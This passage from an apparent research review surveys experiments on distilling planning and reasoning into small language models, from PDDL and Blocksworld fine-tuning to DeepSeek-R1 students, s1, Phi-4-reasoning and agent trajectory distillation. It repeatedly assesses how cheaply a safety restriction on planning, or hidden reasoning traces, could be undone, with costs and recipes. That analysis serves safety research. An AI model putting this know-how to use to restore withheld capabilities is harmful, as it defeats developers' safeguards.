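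The networks had trouble learning the task on larger graphs, and neither adding parameters nor writing out the search solved this. The failure of writing out the search seems to conflict with the success of the networks trained on A* traces. The reason may be that a network can work out a position's neighbors in a maze from its coordinates, but in an arbitrary graph it has to look up each neighbor in a long list.

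The chess network of Ruoss and colleagues, which plays at grandmaster level without explicit search, learned from even less than finished plans. It was trained on Stockfish's evaluations without the lines of play behind them. It had 270 million parameters, about the size of the Stream of Search model, but trained on roughly 30,000 times as many examples. That ratio means little by itself because chess is much harder than Countdown, but Lehnert and colleagues also found, on identical mazes, that students need more examples when they can't see the search. Hiding the search therefore makes a planner harder to copy. How much protection this gives depends on how many answers the copier can collect, and Stockfish can evaluate positions continuously for only the cost of electricity.

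### Blocksworld and PDDL

Experiments with pretrained language models mostly use a different kind of problem, written in the Planning Domain Definition Language (PDDL), which researchers in automated planning use. One file describes a domain by listing the kinds of facts that can be true and the available actions, with the conditions each action needs and the changes it makes. Another file describes a particular problem in that domain by listing the objects, the starting state and the goal. A program called VAL can check whether a plan is valid.

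Blocksworld is the best-known domain. A hand moves one block at a time and can pick up a block only if nothing is on top of it. Suppose blocks a, b and c are all on the table, and the goal is to have a on b and b on c.

| Action in PDDL | What has to be true first | Result |
|---|---|---|
| (pick-up b) | b is on the table with nothing on it, and the hand is empty | The hand holds b |
| (stack b c) | The hand holds b, and nothing is on c | b is on c |
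| (pick-up a) | a is on the table with nothing on it, and the hand is empty | The hand holds a |
| (stack a b) | The hand holds a, and nothing is on b | a is on b, and b is on c |

The order matters. Putting a on b first is legal and achieves half of the goal, but the hand then can't move b onto c because a is on top of it. A planner has to anticipate this or undo the move.

Early language models were very bad at planning. In *On the Planning Abilities of Large Language Models*, Valmeekam, Sreedharan and colleagues (2023) gave GPT-3 problems with at most five blocks, each with one worked example. It solved 1% of them. Fine-tuning on 1,000 problems and their plans raised this to 16.4% (82 of 500). Of 50 people who tried one problem each, 39 succeeded.

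Language models can now easily learn to solve small Blocksworld problems. Emami, Qiang and Graf (2026), in *A Close Look At World Model Recovery in Supervised Fine-Tuned LLM Planners*, fine-tuned Gemma 2, an open-weight model with 9 billion parameters, on about 22,000 plans for problems with three to five blocks. The model then reached the goal on almost every new problem of the same size. How well it does when the problems change is a harder question.

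### Inside and outside the trained domain

Belcamino, Attolino and colleagues (2026) report the most discouraging result in *On the Generalization Gap in LLM Planning*. They fine-tuned Qwen3-1.7B using 40,000 problems and plans from ten PDDL domains, a fifth of which they kept for validation. On new problems from those domains, 82.9% of the model's plans were valid, with rates ranging from 16% in a domain about satellites to 100% in two others. It solved none of the 500 problems from Rover and Briefcase, two domains it hadn't trained on.

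The failed plans were correctly written and seldom broke a rule, but they looped or wandered without getting closer to the goal. The model had learned to read a new domain's actions but lacked a way to choose among them.

Even within the trained domains, the model's performance depended on how the problems and plans were written. When Belcamino and colleagues replaced the names of actions and objects with arbitrary symbols in both training and testing, the average score fell to 71.4%, and one domain fell from 98% to zero. Removing the time stamps and brackets from the plans, which did not change their meaning, cut the Blocksworld score from 90% to 4%. Reinforcement learning using VAL to check the plans restored most of the lost performance and brought Blocksworld back to 92%, but scores in the two unseen domains stayed at zero. The researchers had to start this reinforcement learning from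 a model already trained on plans, because the original model earned too few rewards to learn from.

Emami and colleagues found the same split between learning the rules and reaching the goal. They compared students trained on a solver's plans with students trained on random sequences of legal moves, where the goal was the state in which the sequence ended. The students trained on random moves learned the rules much better. In 80% of test plans, they gave every legal next move a higher probability than every illegal one, compared with 9% for students trained on the solver's plans. But on problems with six blocks, one more than in training, the random-move students never reached the goal, although 72% of their plans contained only legal moves.

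The students trained on the solver's plans reached the goal in 59% of six-block problems and 6% of ten-block problems, with large differences between training runs. Training on random sequences that never returned to an earlier state gave similar results on six-block problems, so exploring more widely can partly replace a solver. Probes of the networks' internal activity could tell legal from illegal moves in every case, so this information was present even on the larger problems, where the students usually failed.

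Other studies report more encouraging results. In *Teaching LLMs to Plan*, Verma, La and colleagues (2025) trained the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 on plans that explained why each action was or wasn't allowed. The model then wrote its own plans, VAL identified the errors, and the researchers trained the model on the corrections. With this method, called PDDL-Instruct, accuracy rose from 28% to 94% in Blocksworld, from 11% to 79% in a delivery domain called Logistics, and from 1% to 64% in Mystery Blocksworld, which is Blocksworld with misleading names.

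*Search, Fail, Recover* (Beresnev, Makharev and colleagues, 2026) trained a model on its own failed searches. In the main test, the model moves through a graph but is shown only the exits from its current position, so a reasonable move may prove wrong several steps later. The researchers first fine-tuned the model on correct paths and let it explore. A checker marked the failures, and each failed branch became a training example whose correct answer was to return to the point where the branch began. With 300 training problems, a model with 0.6 billion parameters solved 76.5% of new graphs, compared with 3.8% after fine-tuning on correct paths alone.

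Part of that search runs outside the model. When the model outputs a command to go back, a separate program deletes the failed branch and can leave a short note about what went wrong. The model still has to choose when to abandon a branch and which earlier choice to return to, and nearly half of its returns went to the exact choice that had caused the failure. The gains were smaller on other puzzles. A 4-billion-parameter model's score on small Sudoku grids rose from 65% to 82%. Its Blocksworld score rose from 29% to 50% according to the paper's results table, although the abstract gives a gain of only 13 points.

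| Study | Student | Trained on | New problems of the same kind | Further away |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Belcamino and colleagues | Qwen3, 1.7 billion parameters | Plans from ten domains | 82.9% | 0% in two new domains |
| Emami and colleagues | Gemma 2, 9 billion | Solver's plans, three to five blocks | About 100% | 59% with six blocks, 6% with ten |
| Verma and colleagues | Llama 3, 8 billion | Plans with each step explained and checked | 94% in Blocksworld | No domain named as held out |
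| Beresnev and colleagues | Qwen3, 0.6 billion | Successful and failed branches | 76.5% on hidden graphs | Not tested in another domain |

Comparing the tests resolves most of the disagreement. Verma and colleagues describe their test domains as unseen and conclude that the method improves planning across domains. But their sample training prompts come from Blocksworld, and they don't name a domain that they left out of training. The model could have made its large gains in three domains by learning each one separately. Verma and colleagues also say that ordinary fine-tuning transfers poorly to new problems, which is what Belcamino and colleagues found.

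The training material also differs. Belcamino's student models were trained on finished plans and had to produce a plan straight away, with no space to try a step and undo it. A model in that position would be expected to loop if it can identify legal moves but not predict where they lead. Students that learn to explain their steps or backtrack from errors have a procedure that could, in principle, work in any domain. None of these studies tested that by training on searches from many domains and then trying a new one, the experiment that would matter most for a restriction on planning. Belcamino and colleagues caution that ten domains and a single small model may be too few for general planning ability to appear.

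Restoring planning within one domain already takes very little compute. Belcamino and colleagues needed about 54 hours on a single workstation graphics card, and Verma and colleagues needed 30 hours on two gaming cards. If a restriction only kept a released model from planning in one well-specified setting, someone with a solver for that setting could soon undo it. It is much less certain from this evidence that the same person could restore planning in general.

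### Frontier models and classical planners

Results from larger models show that language models don't inevitably fail outside the domain they were trained on. For *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2026) wrote 360 new problems in eight domains, some with hundreds of blocks. Each prompt included two solved examples, both from other domains. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 245 problems, the best classical planner they tested solved 234, GPT-5 solved 205, and GPT-3.5 solved none.

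The researchers also replaced every name with a random string. Gemini 3.1 Pro still solved 231 problems, while GPT-5 dropped to 152. Gemini's reasoning traces show that it often recognized four of the domains, such as Sokoban from its grid and boxes, so earlier exposure to them may have helped. In the four domains it never recognized, it solved only seven fewer problems after the renaming, whereas GPT-4.1 went from 20 solved problems to none.

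DeepSeek-R1 solved 157 of the original problems and 93 of the renamed ones. Classical planners still use much less computation, often finding a plan within seconds on one processor core, so they are the more practical teachers for problems already written in PDDL. For other tasks, a student model would have to learn from a model like R1.

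## Experiments distilling large reasoning models into small open models

When the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, it also released six smaller models trained on reasoning traces. These traces often amount to a written search, but no fixed algorithm produced them, so researchers can't check them line by line as Lehnert and colleagues could with A*. Most of the tests of these models are competition math problems. Trying approaches and abandoning those that fail helps with these problems, but they don't involve choosing actions in a changing world.

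### How DeepSeek trained its students

Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1*, describe a simple procedure:

1. They collected reasoning problems with known answers, and a partly trained version of R1 wrote several responses to each.
2. They kept only the responses with correct answers. Where a fixed rule couldn't judge an answer, another model, DeepSeek-V3, compared it with the reference.
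3. They threw out traces that mixed languages or contained long paragraphs or blocks of code.
4. They added about 200,000 examples of other work, such as writing, translation and factual questions.
5. They fine-tuned each student on the whole collection two or three times over, by imitation alone.

The collection held 804,745 examples averaging 5,355 tokens, for a total of about 4.3 billion tokens. Math made up nearly half of the examples and code about a quarter. Logic puzzles, the category closest to planning, made up 1.3%. Because the correctness check covered only the final answer, a trace with several mistakes could pass if it reached the right answer. The students' training data therefore included many examples of recovery from error.

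| Model | Student's starting point | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5-billion student | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 28.9% | 83.9% | 16.9% |
| 7-billion student | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 55.5% | 92.8% | 37.6% |
| 8-billion student | Llama-3.1-8B | 50.4% | 89.1% | 39.6% |
| 14-billion student | Qwen2.5-14B | 69.7% | 93.9% | 53.1% |
| 32-billion student | Qwen2.5-32B | 72.6% | 94.3% | 57.2% |
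| 70-billion student | Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct | 70.0% | 94.5% | 57.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | | 79.8% | 97.3% | 65.9% |
| GPT-4o (May 2024) | | 9.3% | 74.6% | 32.9% |

AIME is an American math competition for strong high school students. Its answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so guessing rarely helps. MATH-500 is a broader set of competition problems, and LiveCodeBench tests programming. Even the smallest distilled model beat GPT-4o, a much larger chat model, on both math tests, but not on LiveCodeBench.

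The best available scores for the 32-billion-parameter student before distillation come from *s1* (Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues, 2025), which tested the chat version of the same Qwen model. It solved 26.7% of the AIME problems and 84.0% of MATH-500. DeepSeek started from the base version, so the comparison is approximate, but it suggests a gain of roughly 46 points on AIME.

Smaller differences on AIME mean little, because each year's competition has only 30 problems. In *Phi-4-reasoning Technical Report*, Abdin, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) ran DeepSeek's 70-billion-parameter student 50 times on the 2025 problems and got scores from 30% to 70%. The table's 2.6-point gap between the 32-billion and 70-billion students is too small to show which is better.

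Extra attempts alone don't produce gains of this size. Taking the most common of 64 answers to each AIME problem raised GPT-4o's score only from 9.3% to 13.4%. Guo and colleagues attribute the small gain to the attempts being independent, so none could build on or correct another. In a long trace, later steps can build on and correct earlier ones.

This success would have surprised many researchers in 2023, when *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues) found that open models trained on ChatGPT's answers copied its style well but gained little ability on tasks the examples didn't cover. ChatGPT's answers included little of the work behind them. By 2025, models could be trained on R1's traces, which contained thousands of tokens of that work. The student models had changed too. *LIMO* (Ye, Huang and colleagues, 2025) reports that Llama 3's developers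 used 3.7 trillion tokens for mathematical reasoning alone, about twice the entire training set of Llama 2.

### Long reasoning without a teacher

Suppose every company with a planning model kept its traces secret. Someone could still try reinforcement learning, as DeepSeek did with R1-Zero, the predecessor of R1. They started from DeepSeek-V3-Base, a model that had only been through pretraining, and gave it no worked examples. For each question the model wrote 16 responses. A program rewarded correct answers and the use of markers around the reasoning, and the training then compared each response with the rest of its group:

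$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_{16})}{\text{std}(r_1, \dots, r_{16})}$$

Here r_i is the reward for response i, "std" is the standard deviation of the 16 rewards, and A_i, the advantage, determines how strongly the update makes that response more or less likely. Suppose four responses are correct. Counting only the reward for correctness (1 or 0), the mean is 0.25, so each correct response gets an advantage of about 1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. If all 16 are wrong, they have the same reward and the model learns nothing from that question.

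The base model solved 15.6% of the AIME 2024 problems, and training raised this to 77.9%. (*Brief analysis of DeepSeek R1 and its implications for Generative AI* (2025) and other early accounts give 71.0%, the figure from before DeepSeek revised its paper.) The responses grew longer during training, and words like "wait", "mistake" and "verify" became five to seven times as common. Accuracy jumped at step 8,200, when DeepSeek doubled the maximum response length to 65,536 tokens. The old limit may have kept the model from using its full ability to reason at length.

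R1-Zero is weaker evidence about a model without planning than it first appears. Guo and colleagues acknowledge that the base model's web data included many answers written by OpenAI's models, and that its math and code data had exposed it to a lot of reasoning. As a check, they applied reinforcement learning to Qwen2-Math-7B, which was released in August 2024, before the first OpenAI reasoning model. It reached 22.3% on AIME 2024, compared with 7.9% for the ordinary chat version, so the method probably doesn't depend on leaked traces from reasoning models. But Qwen2-Math is specialized for math, and DeepSeek's earlier attempts with general models of 7 and 16 billion parameters had failed, with the models repeating themselves as their responses got longer. Reinforcement learning seems to need a model that is already fairly capable.

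DeepSeek also compared distillation with reinforcement learning on the same 32-billion-parameter Qwen base model. After more than 10,000 updates of reinforcement learning, the model scored 47.0% on AIME and 40.2% on LiveCodeBench. The distilled version scored 72.6% and 57.2%. At 512 responses per update, reinforcement learning required more than five million attempts, while the distilled model learned from about 800,000 stored examples. The comparison leaves out the cost of training the teacher, which someone copying its output doesn't have to pay.

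Keeping traces secret would therefore have made recovery slower and less complete in this case, but wouldn't have prevented it. Secrecy might be more effective for tasks where success is hard to check. Guo and colleagues say they couldn't build reliable rewards for tasks like writing, and that slow tests limited their use of reinforcement learning in software engineering. Many real plans are also hard to check, because nobody knows for months whether they worked.

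### How few traces are enough

Muennighoff and colleagues wanted the simplest training method that would work. They gathered 59,029 questions and had Google's Gemini Flash Thinking model write a reasoning trace and answer for each. After removing badly formatted examples and most of the questions that either of two Qwen models could already solve, they picked 1,000 examples from 50 subject areas, favoring longer traces. They then fine-tuned the 32-billion-parameter Qwen chat model on these examples.

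| Training of a 32-billion Qwen2.5 model | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary chat version | 26.7% | 84.0% | 49.0% |
| Reinforcement learning, no traces | 47.0% | 91.6% | 55.0% |
| 1,000 selected traces (s1) | 50.0% | 92.6% | 56.6% |
| DeepSeek's 800,000 examples | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |

GPQA Diamond is a set of graduate-level science questions. On all three tests, training on a thousand traces worked about as well as DeepSeek's reinforcement learning. Training on the much larger collection still worked better, especially on AIME.

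Only 53.6% of the thousand traces reached a correct answer. Muennighoff and colleagues kept the others because they wanted examples of the reasoning process, whether or not it succeeded. Similarly, the student models in the experiments by Stechly and colleagues learned from traces that belonged to other problems. The correctness of training traces may matter less than DeepSeek's filtering implies, though Muennighoff and colleagues didn't test training on only correct traces.

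The choice of examples mattered a great deal. Training on a thousand examples chosen at random gave 36.7% on AIME, and a thousand chosen only for variety gave 26.7%, no better than the model before fine-tuning. All 59,000 gave 53.3%, but the 95% confidence interval for the difference from the original thousand runs from 13 points worse to 20 points better, so it is unclear whether the other 58,000 helped. The teacher probably matters too. Two other 32-billion-parameter models each learned from 17,000 examples. The one trained on R1's traces scored 63.3% on AIME, and the one trained on traces from QwQ, a smaller reasoning model, scored 43.3%.

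Once the student could write long traces, Muennighoff and colleagues made it reason for longer without further training. Whenever it was about to end its reasoning, they blocked the end marker and inserted the word "Wait", which often led it to recheck its work. This raised its AIME score from 15 to 17 out of 30, but repeating it too many times sent the student into loops.

Ye and colleagues got similar results with 817 examples, reaching 57.1% on AIME and 94.8% on MATH. Earlier models trained on about a hundred times as many examples scored 6.5% on AIME. But the 817 problems came from a pool of tens of millions, and the researchers discarded the easier ones using R1 and a model distilled from it, which they couldn't have done before reasoning models existed.

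Both groups think the examples bring out an ability the model acquired in pretraining. If so, a thousand examples can restore reasoning to a model that has already read an enormous amount of it, but could be far too few for a model whose developers kept such material out of its training data. Ye and colleagues also list planning among the abilities future work should test, so their result doesn't establish that a few hundred examples would restore planning.

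### What one run costs

Muennighoff and colleagues trained their model for 26 minutes on 16 Nvidia H100 chips:

$$16 \times \frac{26}{60} \approx 6.9 \text{ GPU-hours}$$

Guo and colleagues assume a rental price of $2 an hour for the H800, a similar chip. At that price, the run would cost about $14, and it would still be inexpensive if the true price were several times higher. Training on all 59,000 examples took 394 GPU-hours, or about $790 at the same price.

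The $14 leaves out most of what made the result possible:

- **Pretraining.** Qwen's developers had already trained the model on trillions of tokens. Anyone who downloads open weights gets this for free.
- **Making the traces.** Muennighoff and colleagues generated 59,000 traces to end up with 1,000, and used other models to grade answers and sort the questions by subject. DeepSeek spent about 5,000 GPU-hours, or $10,000, creating its fine-tuning data. Training R1-Zero and R1 took another 142,000 GPU-hours, or $284,000, on top of pretraining.
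- **Failed runs.** The published time covers one successful run. It doesn't include the other selections of 1,000 examples or any earlier experiments, let alone the researchers' salaries.

How much these omissions matter depends on what someone is trying to restore. Repeating the s1 experiment costs little more than the computing time, because its traces and code are public. Restoring planning to a restricted model would mean finding suitable traces and a recipe that works, and the first person to do it would have to pay for the failed attempts, though anyone who later copied the published recipe would not. If the restriction had removed material from pretraining, a cheap run might not work at all, and the relevant cost would be that of putting the material back.

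### From math and code to planning problems

Phi-4-reasoning comes closest to testing whether distillation can improve planning without planning examples. Abdin and colleagues took Phi-4, a 14-billion model from Microsoft, and fine-tuned it on responses to more than 1.4 million prompts. OpenAI's o3-mini had written the responses, including long reasoning traces. The prompts mainly covered math, science, code and safety. The researchers then tested the model on several kinds of problem that they had not set out to teach:

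- **Calendar planning.** The model has to find a meeting time that suits everyone. One example involves ten people and a 90-minute meeting, with ten-minute gaps before and after it and no start before 10:00. The model correctly chose 14:10 on Monday.
- **The traveling salesman problem.** The model looks for the shortest route through a set of places.
- **3SAT.** The model has to make each of several variables true or false so that a whole list of conditions holds. Each condition involves three variables, and a choice that satisfies one can break another.

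Accuracy on these tasks was 30 to 60 percentage points higher than Phi-4's, comparable to the gain of more than 50 points on math. The original Phi-4 was also prompted to think step by step in these tests, so it could reason in writing.

Abdin and colleagues made a second version, Phi-4-reasoning-plus, by adding a short period of reinforcement learning on about 6,000 math problems. Its average score on the 2025 AIME rose from 63.1% to 78.0%, and it gained about 5 points on the traveling salesman problem. On calendar planning and 3SAT, it wrote longer traces without becoming more accurate overall. Most of the improvement in planning therefore came from imitating o3-mini.

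This result is much better than that of Belcamino and colleagues, whose student model failed every problem in two new planning domains. Their student was about an eighth the size of Phi-4-reasoning and was trained on finished plans. Phi-4-reasoning was trained on o3-mini's attempts and corrections, though mostly on other kinds of problem. The comparison suggests that learning how to search transfers better than learning from finished plans, but the experiments differ in too many ways to be sure.

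Microsoft draws a stronger conclusion, calling reasoning "a transferable meta-skill" that supervised fine-tuning alone can teach. This calls for some caution, because the company describes the planning tests as only "nominally" outside the training domains, and the final training mixture included logic puzzles. Programming problems also often involve finding routes or satisfying constraints. Abdin and colleagues screened the training data for overlap with a long list of tests, but the list doesn't include the calendar, traveling salesman or 3SAT problems.

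The bigger uncertainty is how much Phi-4 could already do. Its developers had designed its pretraining data around reasoning and complex problem solving, and the fine-tuning prompts were chosen to be at the edge of its existing ability. Fine-tuning may mainly have taught it to use that ability for longer and check the results. However, the model began using reasoning markers very early in training, while its accuracy kept rising much later. Abdin and colleagues take this as a sign that it was learning to reason, not just copying a format. That seems right, but a model could show the same pattern while getting steadily better at using what it already knew.

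A cleaner experiment would fine-tune two models of equal size on the same traces, one pretrained normally and the other without worked reasoning. If both learned to plan, the ability would have come from the traces. If only the normally pretrained model did, restricting pretraining might prevent this kind of distillation from restoring planning. For now, Phi-4-reasoning is good evidence against a weaker restriction, in which a developer pretrains a model normally and only leaves planning problems out of the later training. Fine-tuning on traces about math and code could be enough to overcome that restriction.

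The tests also cover only a small part of planning. Every fact is in the prompt, nothing changes while the model works, and the whole answer fits in one response. Real tasks often require knowledge that isn't in the prompt, and the training did little to supply it. On a test that asks for lists of books from memory, the model named 4.9% of the correct books, down from 8.2%. The 2023 warning about imitation still seems to hold for facts, so a student model might learn how to search for a plan without learning enough about the world to find a good one.

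Phi-4-reasoning also shows how quickly scores for small models go out of date. Without reinforcement learning, it averaged 63.1% on the 2025 AIME, while DeepSeek's 70-billion-parameter student, released earlier the same year, averaged 51.5%. Scores from early 2025 are best read as a record of what each method added at the time, and the same method can achieve different results with a newer starting model.

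### When the student is very small

Hubinger and colleagues suggested limiting a network's capacity as one way to keep it from learning to search. Distillation gives some support to this idea, but less than early results suggested. Li, Yue and colleagues (2025), in *Small Models Struggle to Learn from Strong Reasoners*, trained ten models on solutions to the same 7,500 math problems. They compared long traces from QwQ, full of second thoughts, with short, direct solutions from an ordinary Qwen model. These are the average scores on five math tests for the students from the Qwen family:

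| Student's parameters | Long traces | Short solutions | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 14.8 | 19.5 | −4.7 |
| 1.5 billion | 27.0 | 34.2 | −7.1 |
| 3 billion | 40.3 | 43.4 | −3.1 |
| 7 billion | 48.9 | 47.2 | +1.7 |
| 14 billion | 59.2 | 54.3 | +4.9 |
| 32 billion | 73.0 | 59.3 | +13.7 |

The Llama models followed the same pattern: short solutions worked better at 1 and 3 billion parameters, and long traces worked better at 8 and 70 billion. Li and colleagues suspect that the small models lacked the mathematical knowledge to follow the long traces. A small model specialized in math had much less trouble with them. Mixing one part long traces with four parts short solutions also helped, raising the 3-billion-parameter Qwen model's average to 45.9, higher than either kind achieved alone.

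DeepSeek's 1.5-billion-parameter student did learn well from long traces, but it started from a math specialist and used about a hundred times as many examples, both of which should have helped. Lehnert and colleagues had also taught much smaller networks, with as few as 15 million parameters, to write out A* searches in mazes. A small network can therefore learn to search in a narrow setting with very regular traces, but it seems to struggle with free-form reasoning across a wide subject, especially from a few thousand examples.

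The threshold at 3 billion parameters may also have moved. *Compress-Distill* (Griot, Scotti and Abraham, 2026) found that a student with only 0.8 billion parameters did better when trained on long traces than on shortened ones. The student was a newer model trained on far more examples, and the tests were broader, so this doesn't contradict Li and colleagues. But a developer who relied on small size to prevent planning would have to allow for better training data and better small models, and someone copying a teacher's outputs can pick a larger student.

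### Shortened traces and answers alone

Griot and colleagues had two large open-weight models, Qwen3.5-397B and gpt-oss-120B, each produce about 283,000 reasoning traces with correct answers. Two other models shortened every trace, keeping the essential steps. The shortened traces averaged between 8.6% and 21.0% of the original length. The researchers then trained student models on the full traces, the shortened traces, or the answers alone.

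The scores below are for students of the Qwen teacher, averaged across tests of math, science, medicine, common sense and general knowledge. The researchers trained these students with LoRA, which keeps the original weights fixed and trains a small set of added ones.

| Student | Full traces | Shortened by Llama-3.3-70B | Shortened by Ministral-14B | Answers only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5, 0.8 billion | 52.8% | 50.6% | 50.0% | 39.0% |
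| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 65.7% | 62.0% | 62.1% | 59.0% |
| Qwen3.5, 9 billion | 86.2% | 83.0% | 81.5% | 78.1% |

Full traces were useful but not essential, at least on these tests. They gave the best accuracy for every student, with both teachers and both training methods. The students in this table scored two to five points lower with shortened traces, but shortening cut the training text by at least 70%, and the students wrote much shorter responses.

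Training on answers alone did worst, and it sometimes failed completely when the researchers updated all of a student's weights. Trained this way, the 0.8-billion-parameter model wrote until it hit the length limit on almost every question and scored 0.1%. That score mostly reflects the failure to stop, so the LoRA results are a better guide to what the student had learned.

Griot and colleagues included no planning tests, and many of their questions are multiple choice and need little search. The loss from hiding the reasoning could be larger on problems where the student has to look several steps ahead. Bachmann and Nagarajan's path-finding experiments give some support for this, because the networks failed to learn the one choice that required foresight.

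A company that shows customers a summary instead of the full trace may therefore reveal most of what a student model needs, depending on what the summary includes. When Griot and colleagues truncated the original traces to the length of the shorter rewritten versions, the 8-billion-parameter Llama student did clearly worse than it had with the rewritten ones. Larger students sometimes did as well or slightly better with the truncated traces than with the rewritten ones, but never better than with the full traces.

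## Experiments distilling agents that carry out long tasks

Kopiczko, Blankevoort and Asano (2026), in *CoT-Proxy*, tested Qwen3-4B, a small open-weight reasoning model, on competition math and agent tasks. The model solved about 75% of the 2025 AIME problems. But it completed only 7.3% of the tasks in AppWorld, a simulation of everyday apps such as music players and payment services, and resolved 2.7% of the real software issues in SWE-bench Verified.

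The prompt for an AIME problem states all the facts of the problem, but an agent (a model that uses tools in repeated steps) finds out most of what it needs by acting. Its actions also change the situation it faces next, so early errors can compound.

*A Comprehensive Survey of Agent Distillation across Models, Artifacts, and Harnesses* (Luo, Wang and colleagues, manuscript dated 2027) gives the example of an agent updating a program to work with a new version of a library. The agent runs the tests and finds that the new version lacks a function the program uses. It swaps in the apparent replacement everywhere. One test now passes, but the full test suite shows new failures, so the agent undoes the change, writes a small wrapper instead, and reruns the full suite.

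A trajectory is the record of such a run, containing the agent's reasoning, its actions, and the result of each action, in order. In agent distillation, the student trains on whole trajectories from a teacher. The usual method applies the same imitation loss as before, but only to the tokens the teacher wrote. Test results and web pages stay in the context, so the student learns how to respond to them but not to predict them.

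### Learning from a teacher's actions alone

Kopiczko and colleagues wanted to know whether the student needs to see the teacher's reasoning. Their students were Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-32B, which already reason before they answer. One teacher was Qwen3.6-27B, an open-weight model with visible reasoning. The other was OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna, which gives customers its actions and a summary of its reasoning. The researchers compared three kinds of training example:

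- **Full reasoning.** The student imitates the teacher's reasoning and its action at every step.
- **Actions only.** The space for reasoning is empty, and the student imitates only the action that follows.
- **Actions with summaries.** The reasoning space is still empty, but a short summary of the teacher's reasoning comes between it and the action. The researchers call these summaries CoT-proxies.

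In testing, every student could reason as usual before each action. To keep training from damaging what the students could already do, the researchers added a second term to the loss:

$$\text{loss} = \operatorname*{mean}_{t \in A}\big[-\log P_\theta(y_t \mid c_t)\big] + \operatorname*{mean}_{t \in B}\big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P_0 \,\|\, P_\theta)\big]$$

The first term is the imitation loss, averaged over A, the teacher's tokens, where y_t is the token at position t and c_t is everything before it. The second term averages D_KL over B, the tokens of responses that the student wrote before training, mostly to math and chat prompts. D_KL measures how far the student's current probabilities at each token, P_θ, have moved from its original ones, P_0.

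For AppWorld, each teacher supplied 270 trajectories from 90 training tasks. For SWE-bench, the researchers used 250 trajectories from Qwen and 2,970 successful ones from Luna, all from software projects that the test doesn't include.

| Student | Training | AppWorld, Qwen teacher | AppWorld, Luna teacher | SWE-bench, Qwen teacher | SWE-bench, Luna teacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 billion | None | 7.3% | 7.3% | 2.7% | 2.7% |
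| | Full reasoning | 29.2% | – | 3.9% | – |
| | Actions only | 17.9% | 35.1% | 5.5% | 18.0% |
| | Actions with summaries | 34.5% | 48.2% | 15.1% | 27.8% |
| 32 billion | None | 11.5% | 11.5% | 5.8% | 5.8% |
| | Full reasoning | 27.8% | – | 21.1% | – |
| | Actions only | 25.4% | 44.4% | 14.3% | 27.8% |
| | Actions with summaries | 29.8% | 59.1% | 21.7% | 35.2% |
| Teacher's own score | | 60.7% | 89.3% | 69.3% | 88.2% |

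Training on actions alone at least doubled every score. Adding summaries gave the best result in every column, although it beat full reasoning by a statistically clear margin only for the smaller student on SWE-bench. The SWE-bench results with Luna come from single training runs that used far more data, so they don't show how much of the improvement came from the better teacher.

The content of the summaries mattered. When the researchers shuffled them, pairing each action with a summary from another step, the 4-billion-parameter student dropped from 34.5% to 23.0% on AppWorld and from 15.1% to 3.7% on SWE-bench. Stechly and colleagues, by contrast, found that students learned about as well from A* traces that belonged to other problems. On AppWorld, the students never wrote summaries themselves, so training on the summaries must have improved how they reasoned or chose actions.

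### Hidden reasoning and restricted students

Some providers hide their models' reasoning to prevent this kind of copying, but they can't hide an agent's actions in the same way, because the customer's software has to carry them out. Training on Luna's actions alone raised the 4-billion-parameter student's score on AppWorld from 7.3% to 35.1%.

A provider could still withhold the summaries, which added another 13 to 15 points there. But Kopiczko and colleagues had Qwen3.6-27B explain the recorded actions without access to the original reasoning. Training on these explanations brought the score to 29.0% and achieved about two-thirds of the gain from real summaries. Hiding reasoning therefore looks like weak protection for an agent's skills, though nobody outside OpenAI can check how much better a student would do with Luna's full reasoning.

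It is much less clear that this method would restore planning to a model built without it. Neither student was built that way, and the method depends on the reasoning they already had. When the researchers turned off reasoning in the 32-billion-parameter student trained with summaries, its SWE-bench score fell from 21.7% to 5.1%. The original model scored 4.2% without reasoning, so almost all of the gain disappeared. The student seems to have learned how to use its own reasoning in a new setting. A model without that reasoning would probably need to be trained first on reasoning traces, as DeepSeek's students were, and then on actions.

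The second term in the loss could also interfere, because it pulls a restricted model back toward its restricted behavior. When the researchers computed it on the student's own AppWorld attempts instead of on math and chat, the gain from summaries shrank from 27 points to 1. But someone trying to undo a restriction could leave the term out, and the same student still reached 29.4% without it.

### How far small models have to go

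*PlanBench-XL* (Liu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) is a harder test of planning with tools. It has 327 retail tasks and 1,665 tools. The agent can't see the list of tools, so it has to search for them by describing what it has or what it wants. To check a refund, for example, it may first need an order number, and before that a tool that finds order numbers. Every task takes at least five different tool calls.

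| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 0% |
| Qwen3-32B | 2.8% |
| Llama 3.3, 70 billion | 19.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 51.9% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 63.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 77.1% |

Much of the difficulty is in planning. The weaker models mostly searched forward from the information they had, rather than backward from the result the task required. Llama 3.1-8B, which also scored 0%, made about 17 forward searches for every backward one. Across the ten models tested, those that searched backward more often tended to solve more tasks.

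Even strong models had trouble recovering after an unhelpful step. In 72% of GPT-5.4's failures, the agent made some progress, took a step that didn't help, and never made progress again. In the four models that Liu and colleagues examined closely, the agent had already found a useful tool before 78% of the unhelpful calls in failed runs, so lack of a suitable tool was usually not the reason. When the researchers broke tools so that only the longest route to the answer still worked, GPT-5.4's score fell to 11.4%.

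These scores describe models as released, so they don't show how well a small student would do after distillation. Qwen3-32B also did badly on AppWorld before Kopiczko and colleagues trained it. DeepSeek-V4-Flash did well and its weights are public, so anyone distilling this kind of planning could use it as a teacher without the risk of a provider withdrawing it.

### Stalling, and attempts to fix it

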